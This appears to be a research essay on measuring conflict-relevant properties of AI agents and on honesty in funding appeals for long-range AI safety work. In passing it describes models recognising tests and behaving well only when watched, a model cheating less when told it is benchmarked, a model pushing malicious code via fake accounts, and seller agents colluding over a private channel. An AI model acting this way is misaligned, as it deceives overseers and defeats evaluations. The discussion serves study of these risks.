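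*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. But suppose the misaligned assistant suspects 96% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its chance of planting a hole in any one test falls from 1% to 0.04%, and it has about a two-in-three chance of passing all 1,000. If it passes them all, the company should lower its estimate of the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 40%.

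Cobben and colleagues looked for test recognition only in what the models wrote. Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to read some of the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test was linked to a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

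Tilli thinks this problem is especially serious for simulations that look nothing like the agents' ordinary work. People often ask language models to fix software, but rarely to lead a nuclear power. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave well because it expects to be graded, or recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. This awareness could therefore make Payne's simulated wars more or less violent than real ones would be, and nobody knows which.

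### Measuring properties of agents

Tilli proposes that researchers study the properties that make agents cooperate or fight, instead of treating the outcome of a whole scenario as a measure of cooperativeness. Some researchers would find out how a property affects what happens when agents interact, and others would measure how much of that property a particular agent has.

Tilli lists 27 properties, which participants at a 2025 workshop helped draw up. They include trustworthiness (whether an agent keeps its commitments even at a cost), coerciveness (whether it can use threats effectively) and positional preferences, which include spite. The list also covers how well an agent understands others, how it responds to social norms and whether it looks for deals that benefit everyone.

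The earlier dispute over 100 units shows how the two kinds of work fit together. Spite narrowed the range of splits that both parties preferred to a fight, and that result doesn't depend on who the parties are. If a separate test showed that a model was spiteful, a researcher could predict that two copies of it would have less room to agree.

A researcher can measure one property with many small tasks, each worded differently, so that a single misleading story distorts the result less. Small tasks can also look like ordinary work. To test trustworthiness, for example, a researcher could have an agent promise a supplier an answer by noon and then give the agent a profitable reason to delay. That would be harder for a model to recognise as a test than a war between two invented countries.

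The propensity levels measured in current models may still not carry over to later systems. Tilli expects these propensities to come mainly from training that makes models helpful and harmless, so they are weak evidence about future agents trained differently. The relation between a property and an outcome may carry over better. For example, the next round of training could make a finding that today's models are hardly spiteful out of date, but the calculation that spite leaves less room for agreement would still hold.

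Properties also interact. An agent that always keeps its word is a better partner in a peace deal, but its threats are also more believable. Whether trustworthiness reduces conflict therefore depends partly on how coercive the agent is. The 27 properties form 351 pairs, not counting combinations of three.

Tilli doesn't claim that the list is complete, and also acknowledges that earlier work might become obsolete if the list leaves out an important property or defines one badly. The list may already have two such gaps. It includes how an agent weighs future rewards but not its attitude to risk, although Clifton's analysis found that a taste for risk makes agents more willing to gamble on a fight. It also omits how early an agent binds itself, which matters most in a commitment race.

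Tilli would therefore keep scenario games but use them to test predictions. If agents with little spite and a strong record of keeping promises keep fighting, the researchers have probably missed a relevant property. These tests can reveal only properties that affect present agents, so they would miss one that starts to matter only when agents can rewrite their own code.

### Checking a measurement without the real event

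The Center on Long-Term Risk had considered a similar approach in 2024. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out a plan to measure properties that make AI systems more likely to start or escalate conflicts, including spite, vengefulness, a tendency to make large threats and a preference for risk. The Center's main concern is s-risk, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and particularly the possibility that warring AI systems would create suffering deliberately.

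Taylor wants these measurements to predict what a system would do in a conflict between powerful AIs, but concedes that nobody can check this directly, because researchers can't simulate such a conflict realistically enough and may never be able to. Researchers can instead test whether a measurement predicts behaviour across all the situations they can observe.

Suppose a questionnaire rates model A as more vengeful than model B, but the ranking reverses in a game where an agent can pay to punish somebody who cheated it. Taylor suggests testing which measure predicts behaviour in a new setting. Researchers should also vary the wording slightly, look for cases where a measure gives the wrong answer, and repeat the work on models of different sizes.

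Experimenters also need to be clear about what they are measuring. Punishing a cheat can be a reasonable way to uphold a rule, so a test that counted every punishment as vengeful would give well-behaved agents a bad score. Taylor uses "punitiveness" only for disproportionately large punishments.

The agenda describes experiments, then in progress, in which Maxime Riché tests whether bargaining behaviour spreads from one setting to another. In one, he trains a model to be selfish in games where selfishness means defecting, such as a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and then tests it in games where a selfish agent would benefit from cooperating. In another, a model learns to act spitefully on behalf of a spiteful user, and Riché tests whether it remains spiteful without that user. These experiments test the continuity assumption on a very small scale. If spite learned in one simple game doesn't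 appear in the next, it would be rash to assume that spite measured today will appear in a much more advanced system.

A measure could pass all these checks and still fail when the stakes are high or the damage is irreversible. The games used to test it would probably all have low stakes and reversible damage, so adding more games of the same kind would not show whether it works in those conditions. Repeating the test on larger models is more useful because it may show a trend, but models from one family often have similar training and may share the same peculiarities. Taylor is fairly uncertain whether work on current models will produce methods that transfer, and puts more weight on the skills researchers would gain.

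### Whether bargaining is a harder case than others

In April 2026, when DiGiovanni published the Center's agenda on safe Pareto improvements, a reader asked how testing current AIs could be relevant to the bargaining of the powerful ones that worried the Center. DiGiovanni replied that people in AI safety fairly often study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones, and asked why the method should be especially unsuitable here. (The agenda itself says it is unclear how well evidence from current AIs will transfer.)

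The reply is fair but incomplete. Researchers who worry that an AI might seize power can't stage a real attempt either, so anyone who rejects the method for bargaining should also reject much other safety research. But the method could be common and still be flawed, so DiGiovanni's question deserves an answer.

Bargaining may be harder to predict because its outcome depends on at least two agents and on what each expects of the other, so small errors can have large effects. In the earlier demand game, each side demands 60 if it thinks the chance that the other will demand 40 is above one half. If both put that chance at 48%, both demand 40 and end up with 50 each. If both put it at 52%, they fight. An error of four percentage points in measuring these beliefs could therefore lead a researcher to predict peace when the agents will fight. By contrast, a small error in measuring how well a model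 finds software flaws usually leads to a small error in predicting how many it will find.

Test results can also change the behaviour they are meant to predict. If a published test shows that a company's agent gives in to most threats, rivals will threaten it more, and the company may train it to refuse. By contrast, publishing a test of how well a model finds software flaws doesn't itself change the flaws.

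Today's AI agents also lack the abilities that matter most. A researcher can measure a model's hacking skill by giving it a real program to attack in a sealed environment, but cannot measure its ability to bind its successors this way, because present agents can do that only under rules an experimenter has written.

Bargaining, however, has some advantages as a subject of study. Theory predicts fairly exactly how private information or spite should affect agreement, and most areas of AI safety lack predictions this exact. Agents also negotiate over small things all the time, so researchers can collect plenty of low-stakes cases.

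DiGiovanni's tests avoid some of the difficulty because they look for clear reasoning errors, such as recommending an irreversible demand without considering an obviously better alternative. A researcher can recognise such an error without predicting how a future war would go. It is uncertain whether later models will make the same error, but that is true of errors in any subject. Bargaining seems harder to study than most subjects when the aim is to forecast whether two advanced systems will fight, but no harder when the aim is to find out whether one agent reasons badly about commitments.

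### Predicting the next model

Researchers can test part of the continuity assumption now. They could use older models to predict how a newer one will bargain, write the prediction down before they have access to the newer model, and then compare it with how that model actually bargains.

Researchers would begin by measuring several properties in models of different ages and from different companies, with many wordings of each task. They would then choose a bargaining task that none of the measurements had used, in which agents can fail to reach a deal even when one would suit both. One version could let agents sign binding contracts, and another could let each commit to a demand before seeing the other's. A new model should play against copies of itself and against other models, since results from one kind of pair may not apply to another.

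The forecast has to be more accurate than simple guesses. Suppose a company's last three models failed to agree in 20%, 16% and 12% of games. Guessing that nothing will change gives 12% for the next model, and guessing that the trend will continue gives 8%. A forecast based on measured properties gives 18%, because the new model is more coercive in small tasks. If the new model then fails in 25% of games, all three predictions are too low, but the property-based forecast is off by 7 points and the guesses by 13 and 17. One such success could be luck, so the researchers would need to repeat the exercise with many models and tasks.

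They would also need enough games. Chupilkin ran 80 of each version, so an observed failure rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is too wide to separate most competing forecasts. A thousand games would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points.

A forecast of this kind could easily fail. GPT-4o's 72% success rate in stag hunts would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.2's 31%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a similar example from outside bargaining. It tested models in an environment where they could cheat, with or without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%, but it reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. A prediction based on the older model would have been a drop of about 4 points, when the actual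 drop was 27. The work took only a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative, but the difference is large.

This result also complicates the proposed test. If a new model bargains more peacefully than expected, its training may have improved, or it may simply have recognised the experiment. Anthropic and AISI already disagree in this way about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after a security incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Researchers could run each task with and without a statement that it is a test, and compare the results with records of real negotiations where companies will share them. These comparisons would show how sensitive the result is to the test setting, but they wouldn't settle why the model bargained peacefully, since it may suspect a test whatever the prompt says.

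The researchers should also try to predict further ahead. They could use models from 2023 to predict results for models from 2024, 2025 and 2026, provided that the forecasters haven't seen those results. If accuracy falls quickly with each generation, nobody should trust a forecast about systems many generations away. If it falls slowly, the case for continuity becomes stronger, but only for the kinds of change seen in those years. The arrival of agents that can make binding commitments and inspect each other would be a different kind of change, so a failed test would be stronger evidence against long-range forecasts than a successful one would be for them.

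## Whether citing present harms to fund long-range research is misleading

Tests like these cost money, and a funder may care more readily about petrol prices than about a war between AI systems that nobody has built. A researcher who mainly wants to prevent the war therefore has a reason to open a grant proposal with petrol prices, which a critic could call a bait and switch.

The charge is that a proposal can mislead a funder even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose researchers correctly report that pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations by about 15% and that AI sellers formed a cartel in a test, then ask for money to study "strategic interaction among AI agents". A foundation that wants to protect consumers funds them. They spend the money on surrogate goals, a topic they chose years earlier because they worry about s-risk. The foundation has bought something it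 didn't want, and the work does nothing for the drivers whose losses were cited to raise the money. If the researchers had wanted cheaper petrol, they would have carried out the census of pricing software that Clark and Ershov recommended.

Whether a real appeal resembles this depends on whether the researchers disclose their main motive, whether the work helps with the harm they cite, and whether the funder would still pay knowing both. One of these can be true when another is not. Researchers with a hidden motive might still do excellent work on price-fixing, and researchers who disclose everything might do work that is useless against it. A funder who shares the worry about long-range risks might happily pay for either kind of work.

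### An invented grant

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a foundation is considering a $1 million grant to a project on conflict between AI agents. The project would produce, among other things, a test that a competition authority could use to detect price-fixing by AI sellers. Price-fixing in the sellers' market costs customers $10 million a year. The foundation could instead use the $1 million to pay auditors to examine the sellers' software directly.

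| Use of the $1 million | Chance of ending the price-fixing a year sooner | Average saving to customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI conflict project, if its test works well | 20% | $2 million |
| AI conflict project, if its test works badly | 5% | $0.5 million |
| Audit | 50% | $5 million |

If the test works well, present benefits alone justify the project, because it saves customers twice what it costs. The foundation then gets its money's worth whatever the researchers' motive. If the test works badly, only a benefit in the distant future could justify the project.

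A proposal can mislead even if the project delivers the promised benefits and they exceed its cost. A foundation that cares only about customers should choose the audit, which saves customers $5 million. If the researchers know this and prefer their own project because of their concern about AI conflict, the proposal is misleading because it omits the reason for their choice.

Suppose the foundation does care about AI conflict, and would value the project's results at $30 million if they applied to advanced AI. Let t be the probability that they do. With a good test, the project is worth 2 + 30t million dollars, which is more than the audit is worth if t is above 10%. With a bad test, the project is worth 0.5 + 30t million dollars, so t has to be above 15%. The foundation can't do this calculation unless the researchers tell it about the long-range aim and give an honest estimate of t.

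### What the Center on Long-Term Risk tells donors

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) states the organization's unusual goal, reducing s-risk, at the outset. It then asks for at least $750,000 and offers donors several reasons to give. In a longer version of the appeal, the Center says that people might value some of its work because it addresses failures among multiple AI systems more broadly, whatever they think of s-risk. A donor persuaded only by that reason still knows what the Center is mainly trying to do.

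In the 2024 agenda, Taylor is similarly open about s-risk and about doubts over whether findings will transfer. To explain why the Center might do the work anyway, Taylor borrows Dafoe's distinction between a "product model", in which research is valuable because it answers particular questions, and a "field-building model", in which it is valuable because it produces better researchers. Taylor favours the second partly because the Center will probably change direction in the next few years because of something it learns.

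Taylor plans to spend little time on tasks that don't build the desired skills, such as tuning a remedy to work as well as possible on current models. But a company would need that work done before it could use the remedy. A donor who wants safer agents next year should therefore expect less from this agenda than its list of experiments suggests, and Taylor gives donors enough information to see that.

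The skill-building argument is also hard to check. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, staff admitted that they had no systematic evaluation of their research. The Center can also lose skilled staff. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Taylor, by then research director, left that August. The loss to the field may be much smaller than the loss to the Center, since Clifton now makes grants for a funder of cooperative AI. The value of a donation for skill-building therefore depends on where people later work as well as on what they learn.

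The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* say that most of its research effort would go into an "externally legible empirical agenda", meaning experiments on language models whose value outsiders could recognise. The Center also hoped to gain a reputation as a leader in one area by the end of the year. The document explains that many promising ways to reduce s-risk depend on AI companies, government institutes and other safety researchers, and that the Center wants to work with them. Without that explanation, a critic could suspect the Center of planning to look respectable while pursuing something else.

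The Center on Long-Term Risk settled on studying how models acquire personas, and this work has been useful to people with no interest in s-risk. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers led work on inoculation prompting. In this method, trainers explicitly ask for an unwanted behaviour during training, which makes the model less likely to adopt it elsewhere. Anthropic found the method effective against cheating on training tasks and the wider misbehaviour that such cheating can cause. This is good evidence that research chosen because of s-risk can help with present systems, but it would not justify a fundraising appeal about price-fixing, which is a different problem.

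The Center's communication policy is more awkward. The Center worked with Nick Beckstead, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, on guidelines for discussing astronomical stakes. The guidelines for people focused on s-risk suggest nuance about pessimistic views of the future and "focusing more on practical questions if possible". The Center wrote in its 2022 appeal that its care in communicating about s-risks limited its outreach.

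A critic could fairly say that this policy changes the subject. The reason for it is innocent, since people can easily mistake worry about vast future suffering for a wish that humanity had no future. The Center also made the policy public. Misunderstanding is more likely among people further from the Center. Taylor wants outside researchers to be able to use the Center's measurements without knowing its theories of catastrophe in depth. A university team might then sincerely seek a grant to measure vengefulness in customer-service agents without thinking about s-risk, although the topic exists because of concern about s-risk. That team would have no motive to hide, and its funder would only need to know whether the work will help customers.

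### Who founded the Cooperative AI Foundation, and what it says

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond and colleagues' report and funds much of this research, grew partly out of the Center on Long-Term Risk. In 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to establish the foundation. The Center on Long-Term Risk advised that nonprofit on grants and says the commitment was based partly on its recommendation. Three of its staff set up the foundation, and Lewis Hammond, one of its research fellows that year, joined them. An early version of the foundation's website lists Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk, as a prospective trustee.

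The ties have lasted. The Swiss nonprofit became Polaris Ventures in 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, and is now Macroscopic Ventures. It has funded both organisations, and Clifton is its grantmaking officer and a trustee of the foundation. The foundation has supported the Center's research on spite. According to its EA Forum profile, Macroscopic also invested early in Anthropic, whose tests now provide some of the most vivid examples of AI agents in conflict.

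The original funder took advice from people whose interest in s-risk was public and paid for what they recommended, so it wasn't deceived. If the foundation has misled anyone, it has misled applicants, later funders or the public.

The public heard mostly about nearer and more familiar things. In 2021 the funder described its own purpose as improving "the quality of life of future generations", in a statement on the Cooperative AI Foundation's first website. A listing on a jobs site, Idealist's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, gives climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as examples of the cooperation problems behind its mission. The commentary in *Nature* that announced the foundation begins with digital assistants, recommendation algorithms and self-driving vehicles, which it calls novices at coordinating with other cars. (The Living Library's *Cooperative AI* reprints the opening.)

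Four years later, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) used coordination between autonomous vehicles as its example of a "narrower" application, less exciting to the foundation than work with a very large-scale impact. Even this isn't very close to a bait and switch, because the commentary announced money the funder had already committed, and applicants could read about the preference in the guidelines before they applied.

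The guidelines also state openly that the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives, that results should not depend heavily on features of present systems that will probably change, and that the foundation is unlikely to fund commercially valuable research. They list the most severe kinds of conflict involving AI as an example of a suitable topic. An applicant who read them would know that the foundation was interested in problems well beyond today's pricing software.

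Neither the guidelines nor the mission page mentions s-risk. The mission page says the Cooperative AI Foundation wants improvements over the next 10–20 years or longer, but not that fear of s-risk moved some of its founders. The foundation itself may not share that fear. Its trustees include Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, and people can support research on cooperation for many reasons. Still, the Center's annual review explains more about how the foundation came to exist than the mission page does. The foundation could easily add a sentence about its origins.

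Hammond and colleagues' report mixes present and future in the same way, but they say so openly. In their statement of scope, they say they are mainly concerned with increasingly autonomous and powerful agents, where the effects are most severe. They also promise real-world examples wherever possible. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's public summary, says that most of the dynamics in the report "have not yet emerged". However, Hammond and colleagues overstate some of their examples. They treat the German fuel study, for instance, as stronger evidence of learned collusion than it is, and being open about their aim doesn't correct that.

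Other funders joined in June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $1 million for research on large numbers of interacting agents that belong to different parties. ARIA is a British government research agency, so some of the money comes from taxpayers. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which gives the details, acknowledges that most present cases involve teams of agents working for one party. Applicants have to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

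The funding call partly answers whether funders who don't share the s-risk motive would pay for this research. It offers money for realistic test environments, studies of agent networks, monitoring, and secure ways for agents to establish identity and make commitments. Only the work on commitments bears directly on threats and bargaining, so the call is weak evidence that the same funders would pay for surrogate goals.

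### One project, several reasons

The charge assumes a division between "near-term" and "long-term" AI research that several writers have objected to. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the division was a mistake and that the connections between the two deserved more attention. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone added in 2020 that the labels conflate four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

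Their distinctions help here because a funding appeal can be clear about one and vague about another. Take a study of whether AI agents keep binding contracts. The agents exist now, and companies could use the results within a year. The study might also affect a war decades away, but that benefit is far less certain and far more extreme. Calling the work "near-term" in a proposal describes the agents correctly but doesn't explain why the researchers chose them.

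Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas make a more political defence. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For example, a consumer group and a charity worried about s-risk might both support a law requiring companies to keep records of their agents' negotiations, the group to catch cartels and the charity to catch threats. Neither deceives the other by supporting the law for its own reasons.

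The defence is stronger for laws than for research grants. Both groups can read a law before they support it, and its text will be the same next year. A grant leaves many decisions to the researchers, and their motive will guide those decisions. If the team found halfway through that its agents never threatened one another but often fixed prices, the consumer group would want more work on price-fixing, while the charity would want a new experiment with threats. Taylor expects a change of direction, so a funder has good reason to ask about motives even when it likes the first year's plan.

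Perhaps researchers needn't cite present harms, because an ordinary funder might accept the long-range reason for the work. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They say that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of present citizens, already justifies spending much more on prevention. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, draws on their argument to say that one needn't be a longtermist to worry about the largest risks from AI.

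Suppose a government values preventing one death at $10 million, and a conflict between AI systems would kill a million people alive today. A $1 million grant then breaks even if it lowers the probability of the conflict by one in ten million, since that prevents a tenth of a death on average. Nobody can measure an effect that small, though researchers may be tempted to assume their work achieves it because so little is required. The research could also raise that probability if it makes threats more effective, as Clifton warns it might.

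Cost-benefit reasoning also doesn't cover everything that motivates the Center. A government protecting its citizens would care a great deal about how often AI systems fight. Somebody worried about s-risk might care more about the worst thing the systems would do in a fight, including to beings that don't exist yet. Both could fund a study of spite, but they would rank other projects differently. The argument still lets researchers honestly cite the risk of catastrophe to a funder who isn't a longtermist.

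### What a survey of experts adds

A survey appears to show that specialists value this research whatever its origins. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, each from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores, and three areas of multi-agent research came near the top.

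| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7th |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 8th |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 11th |

Only 53 of the 515 people invited to the survey took part, and only six or seven of them rated each of these areas. If one person had given multi-agent metrics an importance score two points lower, the area would have dropped from 7th to 14th. The survey also asked people to rate areas they knew well, and most of the invitations went to people who had published in the listed areas, so some of the support for multi-agent research probably came from people who do it. The same is true of the other areas, but it still makes the high scores less impressive. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

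The survey's definition of importance matters more to the charge of misleading funders than its sample does. Widespread price-fixing or a market crash could reach the $10 billion threshold, and a war between AI systems would far exceed it. One expert could have given multi-agent research a 5 because of cartels and another because of war, and their answers would look identical. The survey gives a funder some reason to pay for multi-agent research in general, but it doesn't show whether present harms alone would justify the funding or whether the experts had bargaining in mind.

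### Objections from two directions

Some critics think that talk of distant AI risks already takes too much attention from harms that people suffer now. When a 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored actual harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. For someone with this view, citing present harms to raise money for research on distant ones would make the problem worse, because the people harmed now would lose funding as well as attention.

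How much people harmed today lose depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. The $15 million that started the Cooperative AI Foundation came from a funder devoted to future generations, so it is very unlikely that it would otherwise have gone to helping German drivers. The worry is stronger for general science funders and public agencies, which could have spent the same money on present harms. Even there, the 2026 call is for work on agents that companies are beginning to deploy, so some of the benefit should come soon.

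Some people who take the distant danger very seriously also object. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), accuse parts of the AI safety community of publicly backing moderate policies while privately believing that much more is necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people should say what they actually fear, and that listeners respond better when speakers do so without embarrassment.

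Researchers also have a practical reason to be open about their long-range concerns. A funder or regulator who hears only about price-fixing will look for ways to stop it. The obvious one is to keep competing agents from talking privately, since Anthropic's seller agents began to collude as soon as they had a private channel. But two agents in a dangerous dispute might need a private channel to exchange secrets and reach a settlement. Researchers who hide their concern about such disputes could help pass a rule that makes those disputes harder to settle.

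Candour may also leave useful work on present systems unfunded, because some funders will stop reading at the words "astronomical suffering". A researcher could reasonably lead with the benefit that a particular funder cares about, as long as the rest of the proposal states, in words the funder will understand, the main reason for choosing the project.

### Why the answer depends on transfer

A rise in petrol margins is a reason to study conflict between advanced AI systems only if something carries over from one to the other. How strong a reason it is depends on what carries over.

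Citing present harms is much less misleading if the mechanism behind them would also operate among advanced systems. Suppose today's purchasing agents exaggerate how good their other offers are, and deals that would have suited both sides collapse. The same incentive to exaggerate could lead advanced systems to fight. A way for agents to prove their claims might then help companies now and reduce the later danger, so a funder who paid for either reason would get some of what they wanted.

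If nothing but the researchers' skill carries over to advanced AI systems, studying the present harm is little more than practice. Researchers can still honestly tell funders that they study AI sellers to learn how to run experiments on interacting agents, and that the results may help regulators a little. This is a weaker case for funding, but it is much the same as Taylor's.

The examples that would impress a funder most are often the least relevant to bargaining. A stock market crash or a cartel makes a more striking opening than a failed negotiation over spare parts, but only the failed negotiation is a bargaining failure. Researchers who choose their examples for effect will tend to choose the wrong ones, even if they don't mean to mislead.

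Researchers can disclose their motive and still mislead funders. "We are worried about war between AI systems, and the German petrol stations show that it is coming" hides nothing about their aims, but it badly misstates the evidence. An honest appeal would say that the petrol stations provide little evidence about war, that the researchers give the results a 2% chance of carrying over, and that they want to do the work anyway. The foundation in the invented example should turn that appeal down, because at 2% the project is worth $2.6 million even with a good test, while the audit is worth $5 million.
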